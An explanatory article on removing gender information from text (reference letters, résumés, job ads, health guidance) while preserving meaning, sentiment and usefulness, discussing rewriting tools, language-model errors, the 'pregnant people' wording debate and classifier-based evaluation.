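# The trade-off between removing gender information from text and preserving its meaning and sentiment

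## What does it mean to remove gender from a text, and what should survive?

Removing gender from a text means rewording it so that people, or programs that sort and score documents, can infer less about the gender of its writer or the person it describes. Employers, universities, public bodies and private individuals do this to résumés, reference letters, job advertisements and online reviews, by hand or with software. Researchers call gender a *sensitive attribute* in this setting, meaning a property of a person that the rewriter tries to keep others from learning. Words that indicate gender often carry other meaning too, and rewording can remove both.

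Suppose a hospital pharmacist's former manager writes: "She is a lovely colleague, and she found the error in our dosage tables before anyone else did." The lightest rewrite replaces only the words that state her gender: "They are a lovely colleague, and they found the error in our dosage tables before anyone else did." A reader who associates "lovely" with women may still guess her gender. Changing "lovely" to "very likeable" removes that clue, keeps the achievement, and is about as warm. But a rewriter that keeps cutting might produce "They are a colleague who has worked with our dosage tables." That version gives no hint of her gender, but it also removes the praise and the achievement, which were reasons to hire her. This loss is easy to miss because the sentence is still true.

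### Whose gender?

The pharmacist's letter indicates the gender of the person it describes. A kettle review may instead indicate the writer's gender through its vocabulary and asides. Many languages also mark gender in their grammar. A German résumé normally uses *Beraterin* for a woman and *Berater* for a man, where an English one uses "consultant" for both.

A sentence can reveal more than one person's gender. In "As a mother myself, I admired how he calmed the children on the ward," changing "he" to "they" hides the nurse's gender but not the writer's. So whoever sets up the rewriting has to decide whose gender to remove. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between the person spoken about, the person speaking, and the person spoken to, who matters more in conversation than in letters or reviews.

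Grammatical gender needs separate treatment because it is not really a fact about people. *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (Cao and Daumé, 2019) describes it as a way of classing nouns by the agreement they require from other words. When a noun refers to a person, its class often matches that person's gender, but not always. German *die Person* is feminine even when the person is a man, so it does not reveal the person's gender, whereas *Beraterin* (female consultant) does. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) use rules to replace such words, turning *Beraterin* into *Berater* and both *Kaufmann* (salesman) and *Kauffrau* (saleswoman) into the combined form *Kauf-mann/-frau*. The combined form names both genders, while *Berater* is also the ordinary word for a male consultant, so even simple rules like these involve a choice about what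 counts as neutral.

### Explicit and implicit cues

An *explicit cue* is a word whose meaning specifies gender, such as "she", "sister" or "chairman". In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) include names, titles, pronouns and kinship terms, as well as less obvious words like "fraternity" and "sorority". A first name doesn't quite specify gender, but in practice everyone removes names early. English has a limited number of explicit cues. Cao and Daumé compiled a high-coverage list by merging existing online lists, mostly for learners of English, and filtering the result by hand.

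An *implicit cue* makes one gender seem more likely without stating it, because readers or programs have come to associate the cue with that gender. Many people who hear "My cousin is a librarian" will picture a woman, though neither "cousin" nor "librarian" means a woman. *Detect and Perturb* (He, Majumder and McAuley, 2021) gives the example of a reference letter that calls an applicant "adorable". For résumés, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, use "building custom PCs" as a masculine marker and "baking pastries" as a feminine one, and stress that they deliberately picked common stereotypes.

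Implicit gender cues also depend on context. Dinan and colleagues point out that "cup" hints at a man only when it appears with "wear", and He and colleagues note that "elegant" may suggest something different when it describes a student than when it describes the student's theorem. No word list can resolve such cases. When Cao and Daumé tried to hide gender from people reading short passages, they replaced pronouns, names, titles and gendered nouns, but judged it impossible to remove the social cues because these can appear anywhere in a text.

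### Neutral wording and hiding

*Gender-neutral rewriting* means rewording a text so that it no longer states the gender of the people it mentions. *They, Them, Theirs* (Sun, Webster and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "His dream is to be a fireman when he grows up", which becomes "Their dream is to be a firefighter when they grow up". The changes depend on grammar. "Her" becomes "their" in some sentences and "them" in others, and in this example "grows" changes to "grow" while "is" stays, because its subject is "dream". The rewrite is complete once the explicit cues are gone, even if most readers still imagine a boy.

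*Gender hiding* means rewording a text so that nobody can guess gender from it, which requires far more than replacing pronouns. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, define gendered information as anything that is predictive of an applicant's gender. By that standard, a sport, a former employer or a habit of phrasing may all have to be removed. Nobody can list such cues in advance, and many of them are facts about the applicant, so removing them can lose more meaning than replacing a pronoun does. A former employer, for example, may be the strongest item on the resume.

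A text can hide gender without being neutral in its wording. Alexander and colleagues changed every masculine word in their letters to its feminine counterpart, so that all the candidates became "she". They had considered "they" but decided that it risked breaking the grammar. The letters now read as if they were about women, but a reader can't learn a candidate's gender from the pronouns, because every letter has the same ones. Neutral wording can also reveal gender. Sun and colleagues note that some people use singular "they" to express a non-binary identity, so a single "they" letter in a pile of "he" and "she" letters may well reveal the candidate's gender.

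### Classifiers, language models and text vectors

Researchers mostly use a *classifier*, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to test whether a person's gender can be guessed from a text. Its makers show it many examples, say several thousand letters each marked with the candidate's gender, and adjust it until its answers mostly match the marks. It can then predict the candidate's gender from a new letter, usually with a probability. The categories of a *gender classifier* are often only "male" and "female", because many data sets record nothing else. It may rely on patterns that no human reader would notice. If it does no better than chance on rewritten letters, that is some evidence that the rewriting hid the candidate's gender, though a different classifier might still detect it.

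A *language model* is a program that has learned from a large body of text how likely each word is in a given context. Chatbots produce their answers by choosing likely words one after another. Language models can also help with small choices in rewriting. Sun and colleagues had a program write out the possible neutral versions of a sentence, one with "their" and one with "them", and kept whichever version the language model GPT-2 rated as more likely. This works well for grammar, but a language model that fills a blank in a reference letter tends to supply what such letters usually contain, whether or not it is true of the candidate.

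Such programs represent a word or a whole text as a *vector*, a list of numbers. Training gives words with similar uses similar lists, so "nurse" ends up closer to "doctor" than to "forklift". Parasurama and Sedoc made one vector for a whole résumé by averaging the vectors of the skills, job titles and other job-related words in it. This kind of average captures a text's topic well but its claims poorly, because it ignores word order. "The nurse corrected the doctor" and "The doctor corrected the nurse" have the same average. More elaborate vectors do take word order into account. A vector also need not have a number that stands for gender alone, so a programmer usually can't remove gender by deleting a single entry.

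### What the rewriting is for

How much gender has to go, and what has to stay, depends on the purpose.

One reason to remove gender from a text is to make selection fair. NASA's *Guidelines for Proposers to ROSES Dual-Anonymous Peer Review Programs* (March 2025) forbid pronouns that indicate the sex of team members, as well as names and institutions, in research proposals that reviewers judge without knowing who wrote them. The scientific case has to survive because reviewers rate it. The team's qualifications can be left out of the anonymous text because NASA puts them in a separate document, which the panel receives only after it has rated the proposals, and only for those with a realistic chance of selection. A reference letter can't be divided this way because it is entirely about the person's merits. NASA's aim is also fairly modest. The instructions for requesting observing time from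 the second half of 2026 on IRTF, the agency's infrared telescope in Hawaii, state that the goal is to remove bias from the review and "not make identification of the applicants impossible".

Protecting a writer's privacy means hiding implicit cues to their gender as well as explicit ones. Faustini, Tonni and colleagues (2025), in *IDT*, consider someone who posts a product review and does not want a stranger's program to infer their gender from it. Few reviewers state their gender, so the implicit cues may be the only ones to remove. The edited review must still express the reviewer's opinion of the product.

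With inclusive wording, there is often no particular person to protect. A job advertisement addresses whoever might apply, and "salesman" may put some of them off. According to the law firm Ogletree, the European Union's Pay Transparency Directive requires employers to make job advertisements and job titles gender neutral. Member states had until 7 June 2026 to write it into national law. Twenty-two had not fully done so more than three months later, according to Euractiv's *Règles de transparence salariale*. The law firm Crowell, in *EU Pay Transparency Directive*, nonetheless thinks the rule on job titles is clear enough that people can probably rely on it directly in national courts. Neutral rewriting is enough for a job advertisement, provided that the new version lists the same duties and required qualifications.

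The remaining purpose is cleaner training data for language models, which learn associations between gender and occupation from their training text. *NeuTral Rewriter* (2021), which presents a program for rewriting English in gender-neutral form, lists rewriting whole text collections as a planned use. Facts about real people ought to survive that process. Removing Marie Curie's gender would make a collection less informative and arguably less fair. *Acmite* (2026), a method for reducing gender bias in language models, includes a set of instructions for revising the models' own answers. These instructions are more selective, removing stereotypes but allowing an ordinary "she". They keep a female engineer whom the task specifies and who leads on the basis of evidence, but rewrite a nurse portrayed as having maternal warmth and little clinical authority.

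### What should survive

"Keep the meaning" is too vague an instruction for any of these purposes, because a rewrite can keep one part of what a sentence conveys and lose another.

*Semantic content* is what a sentence claims about the world, so a change in it can turn a true sentence false. Suppose a rewriter treats "nursing" as a feminine cue and changes "She chaired the nursing committee" to "They chaired the finance committee". The new sentence is just as favourable, and just as useful to an employer who wants someone able to run a meeting. It is also false. (Neutral words can do this too, when the claim itself depends on gender.)

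*Implication* is what a reader infers without the text stating it. "She is a mother of three, yet she never missed a deadline" might become "They are a parent of three, and they never missed a deadline". Apart from gender, the rewrite keeps both facts and the praise, but it loses the suggestion, carried by "yet", that mothers tend to miss deadlines. Many people would welcome that loss, so implications need not be preserved at all costs, but any change to one should be deliberate and have a reason.

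*Sentiment* is whether a text expresses a favourable or unfavourable attitude, and how strongly. Rewriting "She is bossy in meetings" as "They are assertive in meetings" turns a criticism into a compliment, although both sentences describe much the same conduct and either would tell an employer that the candidate gives instructions readily.

That leaves *usefulness for a decision*, which a rewrite can lose even when a careful reader would find nothing wrong with it. If "She is a registered nurse" becomes "They are a person with a current licence to practise nursing", a screening program that searches for "registered nurse" will pass the candidate over. A rewrite can also stay useful while losing much else. Faustini and colleagues define usefulness through a *retained label*, a category such as a review's star rating that a second classifier should still predict after the rewriting. They call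 this a coarse measure, meant to guard against rewrites that are too radical. It is necessarily coarse, because reviews as different as "The kettle leaked after two days" and "The kettle was far too loud" might both get one star.

Sometimes no rewrite can keep all four, because gender is part of what the text claims. *From Pink and Blue to a Rainbow Hue!* (Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) defines a gender-neutralised revision as one that removes gender-specific language or stereotypes while retaining the overall context and meaning. One of its pairs turns "Women can't park" into "Some individuals struggle with parking", which replaces a false generalisation about women with a statement nobody would dispute. Another turns advice to "dress sexy" to win contracts into advice to "dress confidently", which is different advice. These may be good revisions for a moderator who wants the sexism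 gone, but they would be inaccurate as a record of what somebody said.

He and colleagues raise the same worry about reference letters, where nobody wants the claims to change. They warn that removing bias may also remove meaningful information or subtly alter a sentence's intended meaning. They advise against using such a system as a black box and suggest that someone check its output. This could be the letter's writer, who knows what each sentence was meant to say.

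## When does replacing a gendered word change what a sentence says?

A good way to check a rewritten letter is to look for a situation in which one version would be true and the other false. This is more reliable than judging whether the two versions feel alike. Suppose "She rebuilt the clinic's booking system" becomes "They worked on the clinic's booking system". If the candidate only corrected some spelling on the login page, the original is false and the rewrite is true, so the rewriter has weakened the claim about the candidate's work as well as changing the pronoun.

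Strictly speaking, every rewrite that successfully removes gender changes what the sentence says. "They rebuilt the booking system" can be true of a man, while "She rebuilt the booking system" can't, but the rewriter intended that change. Only changes beyond this one matter. If the rewrite is true whenever the original is, it has only become vaguer. It is worse if the rewrite can be false when the original is true, because it may attribute a false statement to someone who wrote a true one.

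### Broader words

Most neutral words are broader than the words they replace. Every woman is a person, and every sister is a sibling, but the reverse isn't true. Replacing the gendered word does little harm in a plain positive statement, because if "The bank hired a woman" is true, "The bank hired a person" is too. In a negative statement, the replacement can make a true sentence false. If a bank hired forty men and no women, "The bank hired no women" is true, but "The bank hired no people" is false.

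Linguists call a position in a sentence *upward-entailing* if replacing the word there with a broader one always keeps a true sentence true, and *downward-entailing* if only a narrower replacement does. Sentences with "every" or "only" need particular care because the effect of replacing a gendered word depends on its position.

| Original | With the broader word | When is the original true and the rewrite false? |
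|---|---|---|
| The bank hired a woman. | The bank hired a person. | Never |
| The bank hired no women. | The bank hired no people. | It hired only men. |
| Every woman on the staff has a locker. | Every person on the staff has a locker. | The women have lockers and some of the men don't. |
| Every trainee is a woman. | Every trainee is a person. | Never |
| Only one woman applied. | Only one person applied. | One woman and six men applied. |
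| Only women applied. | Only people applied. | Never |

"Never" does not mean that the rewrite is any good. "Only people applied" is true, but nobody would bother to write it.

Replacing a gendered word can also change the meaning of a sentence that contains an exact number, a fraction or a superlative. In "Exactly two women applied" and "the youngest woman on the board", switching to "people" or "person" adds men to the group being counted or compared. Conditions behave like "every". If "woman" becomes "person" in "If a woman on the night shift asks for a taxi, the hospital pays", the hospital is promising to pay for men's taxis too.

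A program that swaps words from a list makes the same swap in all these positions. People usually notice the problem and change something else to compensate. Singh and colleagues had annotators neutralise a collection of sexist sentences, and "Chicks just aren't that funny" became "Some people just aren't that funny". Changing only the noun would have extended the insult to everyone. Adding "some" avoids that but weakens the claim, as it did in their sentence about parking.

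### Titles, firsts and families

Replacing a gendered word often removes only the person's gender from what a sentence says. "The chairman opened the meeting" and "The chair opened the meeting", for example, describe the same event. Most of the replacements in the word list that Sun and colleagues published are of this kind, such as "stewardess" to "flight attendant" and "weatherman" to "weather reporter". The list also changes the singular "policewoman" to the plural "police officers". That may be a misprint, but a program that followed it would turn one officer into several.

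Titles can also name particular things. *NeuTral Rewriter* offers an option that changes "actress" to "actor" and "heroine" to "hero". This is usually harmless, but it would make "She won the award for best actress" refer to a different award at any ceremony that gives both awards, and "The heroine dies in the last chapter" refer to the wrong character in a novel that has both a hero and a heroine.

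Sometimes gender is the point of the sentence. If eleven men led a bank before her, changing "She was the first woman to lead the bank" to "They were the first person to lead the bank" makes the sentence false. "They led the bank" is true but drops the achievement the writer wanted to record. "They were the first person of their gender to lead the bank" keeps the achievement, but any reader who knows something about banks will guess the gender. The rewriter has to choose between recording the achievement and hiding the gender, because no wording does both.

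English lacks commonly used neutral terms for some kinship words. For *GATE X-E*, Rarrick, Naik and colleagues (2024) collected English translations of Turkish, Hungarian, Finnish and Persian sentences and had native speakers of those languages write feminine, masculine and neutral versions. The annotators left out the neutral version where English has no suitable word in common use. For example, few people say "nibling" for a niece or nephew, and "my sibling's child" is not always accurate, because a niece may be the daughter of a husband's sister.

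Family words also distinguish one relative from another. If a program replaces each gendered word separately, "Her mother signed the form, but her father refused" becomes "Their parent signed the form, but their parent refused", which seems to contradict itself. A person would write "One of their parents signed the form, but the other refused", which works unless it matters which parent signed. Replacing a family word in a negated sentence can also make a true statement false. If a woman has three sisters and no brothers, "She has no brothers" is true, but changing it to "They have no siblings" makes it false.

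Some pairs of gendered words describe much the same fact but express different attitudes. Replacing "bachelor" and "spinster" with "unmarried person" would mostly pass the truth test, because the marital status stays the same. But "spinster" is pitying or contemptuous in a way that "bachelor" rarely is, so the neutral phrase makes a description of a woman kinder and a description of a man duller. The truth test does not detect these changes in sentiment, so someone has to check for them separately. Other pairs no longer share a meaning, so replacing "governess" with "governor", for example, changes the person's job.

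### Who "they" are

"Maria told Daniel that she had passed" is clear enough. If "they" replaces "she", the sentence could mean that Maria, Daniel or both passed. A reader can still find the intended meaning, but may choose a false one instead. The truth test for singular "they" therefore has to cover each interpretation that a reader might reasonably adopt.

Sun and colleagues knew about this and tried to exclude sentences that mention more than one person. But their rough filter kept sentences with pronouns of only one gender, so a sentence about two women could pass. One of their examples, "Does she know what happened to her friend?", mentions two people. They warn that their program is not suitable for text that hasn't been preselected to mention only one person. That rules out many reference letters, which tend to mention supervisors, colleagues and clients as well as the candidate. *NeuTral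 Rewriter* has a related limit, because it rewrites all the pronouns in a sentence and can't neutralise one person's while leaving another's alone.

Rarrick and colleagues give "They gave them their umbrella" as the neutral version of "She gave her her umbrella", which was already unclear about whose umbrella it was. "She gave him his umbrella" is clear, but it would become the same neutral sentence. Neutral wording can also make it unclear how many people are meant. If a witness says that three passengers left the car and "she phoned the police", changing "she" to "they" may suggest that all three made the call. Rarrick and colleagues did not start their tests from sentences that were already neutral, because singular "they" is hard to tell from plural "they".

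A person can usually repair the sentence easily by repeating a name or role, as in "the driver phoned the police", or by restructuring it, as in "Maria passed, and told Daniel so." Programs that only swap words can't make these repairs.

### When "he" was supposed to mean everyone

Neutral wording can also bring a sentence closer to what its writer meant. A *masculine generic* is a masculine form used for people of any or unknown gender, as in "Each applicant must bring his passport". The employer presumably wants to see everyone's passport, but the sentence could be read literally as exempting women. "Each applicant must bring their passport" removes that ambiguity. The broader word is more accurate here, although using a broader word after "each" is normally risky. *NeuTral Rewriter* includes an optional list for generic uses of "man", which replaces "freshman" with "first-year student"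 and "manmade" with "human-made".

A masculine generic looks the same as a masculine word that refers only to men. Suppose a club's rules from 1890 admit "any man of good character". A historian who changes this to "any person of good character" clarifies the rule if the founders meant anyone, but makes the club seem more welcoming than it was if they meant only men. Only the club's records or membership list could show which they meant.

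### How English rewriters work, and how they fail

Sun and colleagues used fixed rules to replace "he" and "she" with "they" and to swap nouns from the list. A parser, which works out a sentence's grammatical structure, found the verbs that had to change, and GPT-2 resolved ambiguous pronouns. The researchers ran this combined system over 15 million gendered sentences from Wikipedia and trained a neural translation model on the results, so that it learned to rewrite gendered English as neutral English in one step.

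They tested both on 500 sentences from Twitter, Reddit, news articles, films and jokes, and compared the output with neutral versions that people had prepared. They measured *word error rate*, which is the number of words one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the output into the prepared version, divided by the number of words in that version. The rule-based program had a rate of 0.63% and the neural model 0.99%. Leaving every sentence unchanged would have given a rate of only 12.40%, because most words in a gendered sentence have nothing to do with gender.

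*NeuTral Rewriter* takes a similar approach, using a grammar checker to correct the verbs and about 2.3 million Reddit sentences for training. Its neural version had word error rates of 0.00% on artificial test sentences, 0.02% on Reddit and 0.18% on film subtitles. Rarrick and colleagues later tried to use it but could not reproduce its results.

Most of these programs' mistakes were grammatical. Sun and colleagues' rules turned "She sings in the shower and dances in the dark" into "They sing in the shower and dances in the dark", because the parser missed the second verb. The rules behind *NeuTral Rewriter* turned "He's worked" into "They are worked". Sun and colleagues' systems did worse on feminine sentences than on masculine ones, partly because "her" is ambiguous. Readers can spot these grammatical errors and generally know what the sentence should have been.

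Large language models introduced errors that are harder to see. Rarrick and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to change the gendered pronouns in English sentences to singular "they" and change nothing else. With no worked examples in the instructions, it made 169 errors across the four sets of sentences. About two thirds of these were either changes unrelated to gender (73) or cases in which the model wrongly answered "None", meaning that the sentence needed no rewriting (41). For example, it wrongly treated "He has no capacity to be a teacher" as neutral.

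Several of the unrelated changes fail the truth test even though the resulting sentences look correct. In a sentence from a parliamentary debate, the speaker promised to report "the critical tone your House has adopted". The model changed "your House" to "their House", which attributes the tone to a different institution. In another sentence, it cut "I believe" from "I believe that they have been very successful", which turned an opinion into an assertion. Adding five worked examples to the instructions removed most of the wrong forms of "they", but unrelated changes and false "None" answers still made up most of the errors.

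With those examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo got more sentences exactly right than Sun and colleagues' rules did in all four sets. But its word error rate was higher in three of them, because when it made a mistake it tended to change more words. If someone has to proofread the output, many small, clumsy mistakes may be less dangerous than fewer, more fluent ones.

The same team gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's stronger model, a harder task. Using the original foreign sentence and its English translation, it had to neutralise references only to people whose gender the translator had added. Where pronouns were the only gendered words, its neutral versions exactly matched the human ones in 96% to 99% of cases, depending on the language and the genders in the starting sentence. Where there were also gendered nouns such as "sister" or "uncle", they matched in 45% to 76% of cases. Some mismatches were acceptable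 alternatives, such as "Honorable President" where the annotator had written "Honored President". But when a Turkish annotator reviewed the errors, the most common one was a noun that GPT-4 should have changed and hadn't.

Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so these 2024 percentages shouldn't be read as current error rates. Better models can be expected to improve at grammar and following instructions, but part of the difficulty is that the English text can lack the information a rewriter needs. Rarrick and colleagues show two Turkish sentences that can both be translated as "He asked his sister if she would visit". One uses a gender-neutral word for "sibling", so the translator guessed the sister's gender, and "sibling" would be a more faithful translation. The other specifies a sister, so "sibling" would discard something its author wrote. No rewriter, however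 capable, could tell from the English sentence alone which Turkish sentence it came from.

### What a low error rate leaves out

Word error rate measures how close an output comes to a target sentence. In the tests by Sun and colleagues and in *NeuTral Rewriter*, the target was always a neutralised sentence. The researchers had decided in advance that the text should be neutralised, and the score measures how accurately a program did it. If the target has lost part of the original's meaning, a program that matches it exactly still gets a perfect score.

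One of the pairs from Singh and colleagues turns "Women's sexual desires are less intense than men's" into "People's sexual desires can vary in intensity". The revision drops the comparison between women and men, replacing a claim that may well be false with one that is certainly true. A program that reproduced the revision word for word would still have an error rate of zero. The annotators seem to have been aware that some meaning was being lost. When they rated how much of the meaning survived in one another's revisions, the average was 3.96, on a scale where 5 meant all of it and 4 meant most of it.

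Counting changed words also gives every change the same weight. Replacing "your House" with "their House" counts as one changed word, and so does replacing "older than I" with "older than me", although only the first changes the meaning.

A better test includes sentences that a rewriter should leave alone. *GATE X-E* has some, in which the foreign original already states every gender that appears in the English. GPT-4 correctly left the neutral version unchanged in 88% of these for Finnish, 84% for Hungarian, 80% for Turkish and only 53% for Persian. Many of its failures were like changing "his coat" to "their coat" in "the man has something under his coat". Rarrick and colleagues calculate that accepting such versions would raise the scores to between 91% and 95%. That seems generous, because "the man" still reveals the gender and a reader may now wonder whose coat it is.

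### "Pregnant women" and "pregnant people"

Neutral wording has been especially contested in health care, where it raises nearly all the difficulties described so far. Some people who become pregnant, including trans men and many non-binary people, do not regard themselves as women. To include them, some health bodies and journals have replaced "pregnant women" with "pregnant people". Occasionally they have gone much further, as when a September 2021 cover of *The Lancet* referred to "bodies with vaginas". Inclusive wording was still uncommon in research at about that time. Rioux and colleagues (2022) found it in 1.2% of 500 recent articles on pregnancy.

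*Effective Communication About Pregnancy, Birth, Lactation, Breastfeeding and Newborn Care* (Gribble, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) makes the best-known case against replacing "pregnant women" with "pregnant people". It uses "woman" to mean an adult of the female sex. By that definition, the two phrases cover the same individuals, apart from pregnant girls, and exchanging them in a sentence such as "Pregnant women should have this vaccine" makes hardly any difference to its truth. Opponents use "woman" for a social identity, which makes "pregnant people" the broader term and means the original sentence leaves out some of the patients who need the vaccine. The two sides therefore can't use the truth test to settle the matter until they agree on what "woman" means, which is a large part of their disagreement.

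Gribble and colleagues' strongest examples involve statistics. Replacing "women" with "people" does little harm after "pregnant", which already restricts the group, but "non-pregnant people" includes men. They cite nine documents, including pages from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that compared the severity of COVID-19 in "pregnant people" and "non-pregnant people" when the research had compared pregnant with non-pregnant females. In an Australian government document, the error arose when someone replaced "women" with "people" throughout an earlier version.

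Suppose that severe illness affects 1 in 100 non-pregnant women, 2 in 100 men and 3 in 100 pregnant women. Pregnant women then face three times the risk of non-pregnant women. But if there are equal numbers of men and non-pregnant women, the rate among all non-pregnant people is 1.5 in 100, and pregnant women face only twice that risk. Changing "three times the risk of non-pregnant women" to "three times the risk of non-pregnant people" would therefore make the claim false. Gribble and colleagues fear that such errors lead readers to underestimate the danger in pregnancy. That effect is less certain than they suggest. In this example, a reader who knew the rate among non-pregnant people and tripled it would overestimate the danger, at 4.5 in 100 instead of 3.

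Gribble and colleagues found the same fault in claims that "1 in 8 people" develop breast cancer and "1 in 10 people" have endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. Both figures are for women. Changing the second to "1 in 20 people" would correct it, but they argue that this would make the disease sound rarer and hide the fact that almost everyone who has it is female. The corrected figure could also mislead a woman who wants to know her own risk.

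Replacing "mothers" with "parents" causes a related problem in rules and policies. During the pandemic, many neonatal units limited visits to one person at a time. According to Gribble and colleagues, policies that used the word "parents" without giving mothers priority led to more separation of mothers from their newborns, which harmed breastfeeding. They also argue that the word "people" can obscure women, much as the masculine generics "he" and "men" once did in research and policy.

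Giacomozzi, Muntinga and Pezaro (2025), in *Effective communication about pregnancy, birth, lactation, breastfeeding and newborn care*, a commentary on Gribble and colleagues' paper, answer that "women" is itself inaccurate, because some people who give birth are not women and many women can't give birth. They would rather name the characteristic that matters medically, such as which organs a patient has. They also object that the paper relies on a single copy-and-paste error, which is unfair given the nine documents and the misreported frequencies. A better objection is that these are examples of careless replacement, and that a careful writer could have put "non-pregnant people of the same age and sex" and still kept "pregnant people".

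Pezaro, Pendleton and colleagues (2024), in *Gender-inclusive language in midwifery and perinatal services*, make the fullest moral case for inclusive wording. They argue that prioritizing "sexed" language harms everyone who gives birth, and that midwives have a duty to defend the rights of all of them, most of whom are women. The practical argument is that patients who expect staff to use the wrong words for them may avoid care. Greenfield, Higley and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *A qualitative systematic review of the implications of desexed language*. In five of the six interview studies they reviewed, trans and gender-diverse patients described a fear of being misgendered. One said words like "mother" put up a wall. Gribble and colleagues accept part of this argument. They recommend using a patient's preferred terms in conversation and producing separate materials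 for people who do not identify as women.

There is little research on whether readers understand the neutral wording. The six studies had 80 participants in total, and only 13 were women who were not trans or gender-diverse. All 13 came from one American study of a breastfeeding questionnaire, where most disliked terms such as "chestfeeding" and some called the new wording odd or foreign. Greenfield and colleagues conclude that women who are not trans do not understand or accept such language well, but 13 people's responses to one questionnaire can't support that conclusion. They also note, with better support, that none of the studies tested people with weak literacy or limited English, the readers Gribble and colleagues worry about most, and that nobody has tested whether neutral wording helps or hinders trans readers' comprehension.

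For *Culturally appropriate terminologies in health research*, Nakijoba, Twimukye and colleagues (2025) held 19 focus groups with 146 people in Uganda. Participants found "pregnant person", "a person with a uterus" and similar phrases confusing, funny or shameful. Greenfield and colleagues report that some took "menstruating people" to mean people who are always menstruating, so they misunderstood the phrase rather than merely disliking it. The study is good evidence against exporting English terms to places where they have no history. It is weaker evidence about readers in places such as Manchester, and participants were reacting to the phrases in isolation, where they sound strangest.

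The largest experiment suggests the opposite. Boskey, Kant and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the Relationship Between People's Explicit and Implicit Preferences*, gave 454 American adults, all recorded as female at birth, a gender-specific and an inclusive version of each of two health leaflets, in random order. 58% said they hadn't noticed the difference until the researchers explained the study's purpose at the end. Of the 184 people who said health information should always be gender-specific, only 24% had preferred the gender-specific version of the first leaflet, and 38% had preferred the gender-specific version of the second.

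The leaflets replaced "women" with different terms depending on who was being counted. In one about polycystic ovary syndrome (PCOS), a hormonal condition, "Almost 1 out of 10 women" became almost 1 out of 10 "people who have ovaries", which keeps men out of the calculation. "All women make testosterone" became "Everyone makes testosterone", a broader claim that is also true. Plain "people" replaced "women" in many other places, including "people with PCOS", where the condition already restricts the group. These examples partly answer Gribble and colleagues, who see no easy way to communicate science about female reproduction without sexed terms. They don't answer their point about weak readers. Participants rated how easy the leaflets were to understand, but nobody tested what they had understood, and people who take online surveys can generally read well.

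Canada's vaccine advisers had to choose their wording before the Ugandan study and the leaflet experiment were published. Howarth, Tunis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Summary of approach to inclusive language in vaccine guidance* that the committee has written "pregnant women and pregnant individuals" since February 2024. Its literature search had found only one original study, the same breastfeeding questionnaire, so it relied heavily on consultation. Some people it consulted said that purely neutral wording could confuse newcomers to Canada, and an Indigenous women's group felt it removed their experience as women. Others worried that the double phrase would make gender-diverse patients seem like an afterthought.

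The phrase "pregnant women and pregnant individuals" is logically redundant, since pregnant women are pregnant individuals, but it names both so that both groups can recognise themselves. Repeating "pregnant" also rules out a reading that Gribble and colleagues object to in "women and birthing people", where a reader may take "women" to include trans women, who can't give birth.

The committee makes an exception for data, which it describes in the original researchers' terms. Lo's *Pregnancy Language Update*, a note on the American Medical Association's style manual, is stricter about the researchers' own wording. They can write "pregnant women" if all the participants identified as women, but should use a broader term if they didn't ask how participants identified. Under either approach, a writer has to find out whom the researchers counted before changing "women" to "people" in a statistic.

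## How are gender removal and meaning preservation measured?

Evaluating a rewriter takes at least two scores, one for gender removal and one for meaning preservation, because either goal is easy to reach if the other is ignored. An unchanged reference letter keeps all of its meaning, and replacing it with "This is a letter" completely hides the candidate's gender. Many common scores can also be high for a rewrite that reveals gender or changes a claim.

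### Counting cues and training classifiers

The simplest way to measure gender removal is to count the explicit cues that remain. A program searches each text for listed words such as "she", "Mr" and "sister", and reports the share of texts that contain none of them. This is a reasonable test of neutral wording if the list is good, but a weak test of whether gender is hidden, because it ignores implicit cues. When He and colleagues replaced listed words such as "he" and "she" in reference letters for graduate school applicants, a gender classifier still guessed correctly 74% of the time, down from 92%.

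Accuracy counts a guess made with 51% probability the same as one made with 99%, so researchers often also report *confidence*, the average probability that the classifier gives to the correct gender. Replacing the listed words reduced confidence from 90% to 66%. A rewrite can lower confidence without changing accuracy. For example, if the probability that a candidate is a woman falls from 99% to 60%, the classifier's guess stays the same, but it is much weaker evidence of the candidate's gender.

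### What an accuracy figure has to beat

The accuracy of a program that guesses gender can be compared with the *majority baseline*, which is the accuracy of always guessing the more common gender. Alexander and colleagues had 8,992 letters for applicants to an American anaesthesiology training programme, and 69% of the letters were about men, so always answering "man" would be right 69% of the time. After replacing the explicit gender cues, the researchers trained a small language model called DistilBERT to guess the applicants' gender, and it was right for 63% of the test letters. They describe this as well above chance, although it is below the majority baseline.

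Their detailed results contain better evidence. DistilBERT labelled 40% of the women's letters and 26% of the men's letters as women's. If it had learned nothing about gender, those two rates would be about equal. So the letters still contained some information about gender, though not much that DistilBERT could find.

*Macro F1* is a score that allows for unequal groups. For each gender, *precision* is the share of the letters given that label that deserve it, and *recall* is the share of that gender's letters that the classifier found. F1 combines them:

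$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for women and men. A classifier that always answers "man" scores 0.82 for men and 0 for women, so its macro F1 is 0.41. DistilBERT's macro F1 was 0.58.

Alexander and colleagues next masked the words that seemed to reveal the most about gender and retrained their classifiers. Llama 2, a larger model from 2023, stopped telling the letters apart, and its macro F1 fell from 0.56 to 0.41, exactly the score for always answering "man". Its accuracy rose from 61% to 69%, which on its own would have misleadingly suggested that masking had made gender easier to guess.

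That isn't good evidence that masking hid the applicants' gender, either. With the same method of choosing words to mask, DistilBERT's macro F1 fell only from 0.577 to 0.55, and the score of RoBERTa, a related model, barely changed. Llama 2 may have failed to learn from text full of markers for unknown words. All three models were old by the time the study appeared in 2026, so a stronger one might detect more gender information in the masked text.

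### Old classifiers and new ones

A classifier trained on ordinary letters can identify gender mostly from the words "he" and "she". If a rewriter changes both to "they", the classifier may do no better than chance, but the letters may still reveal gender through subtler cues that it didn't need to learn.

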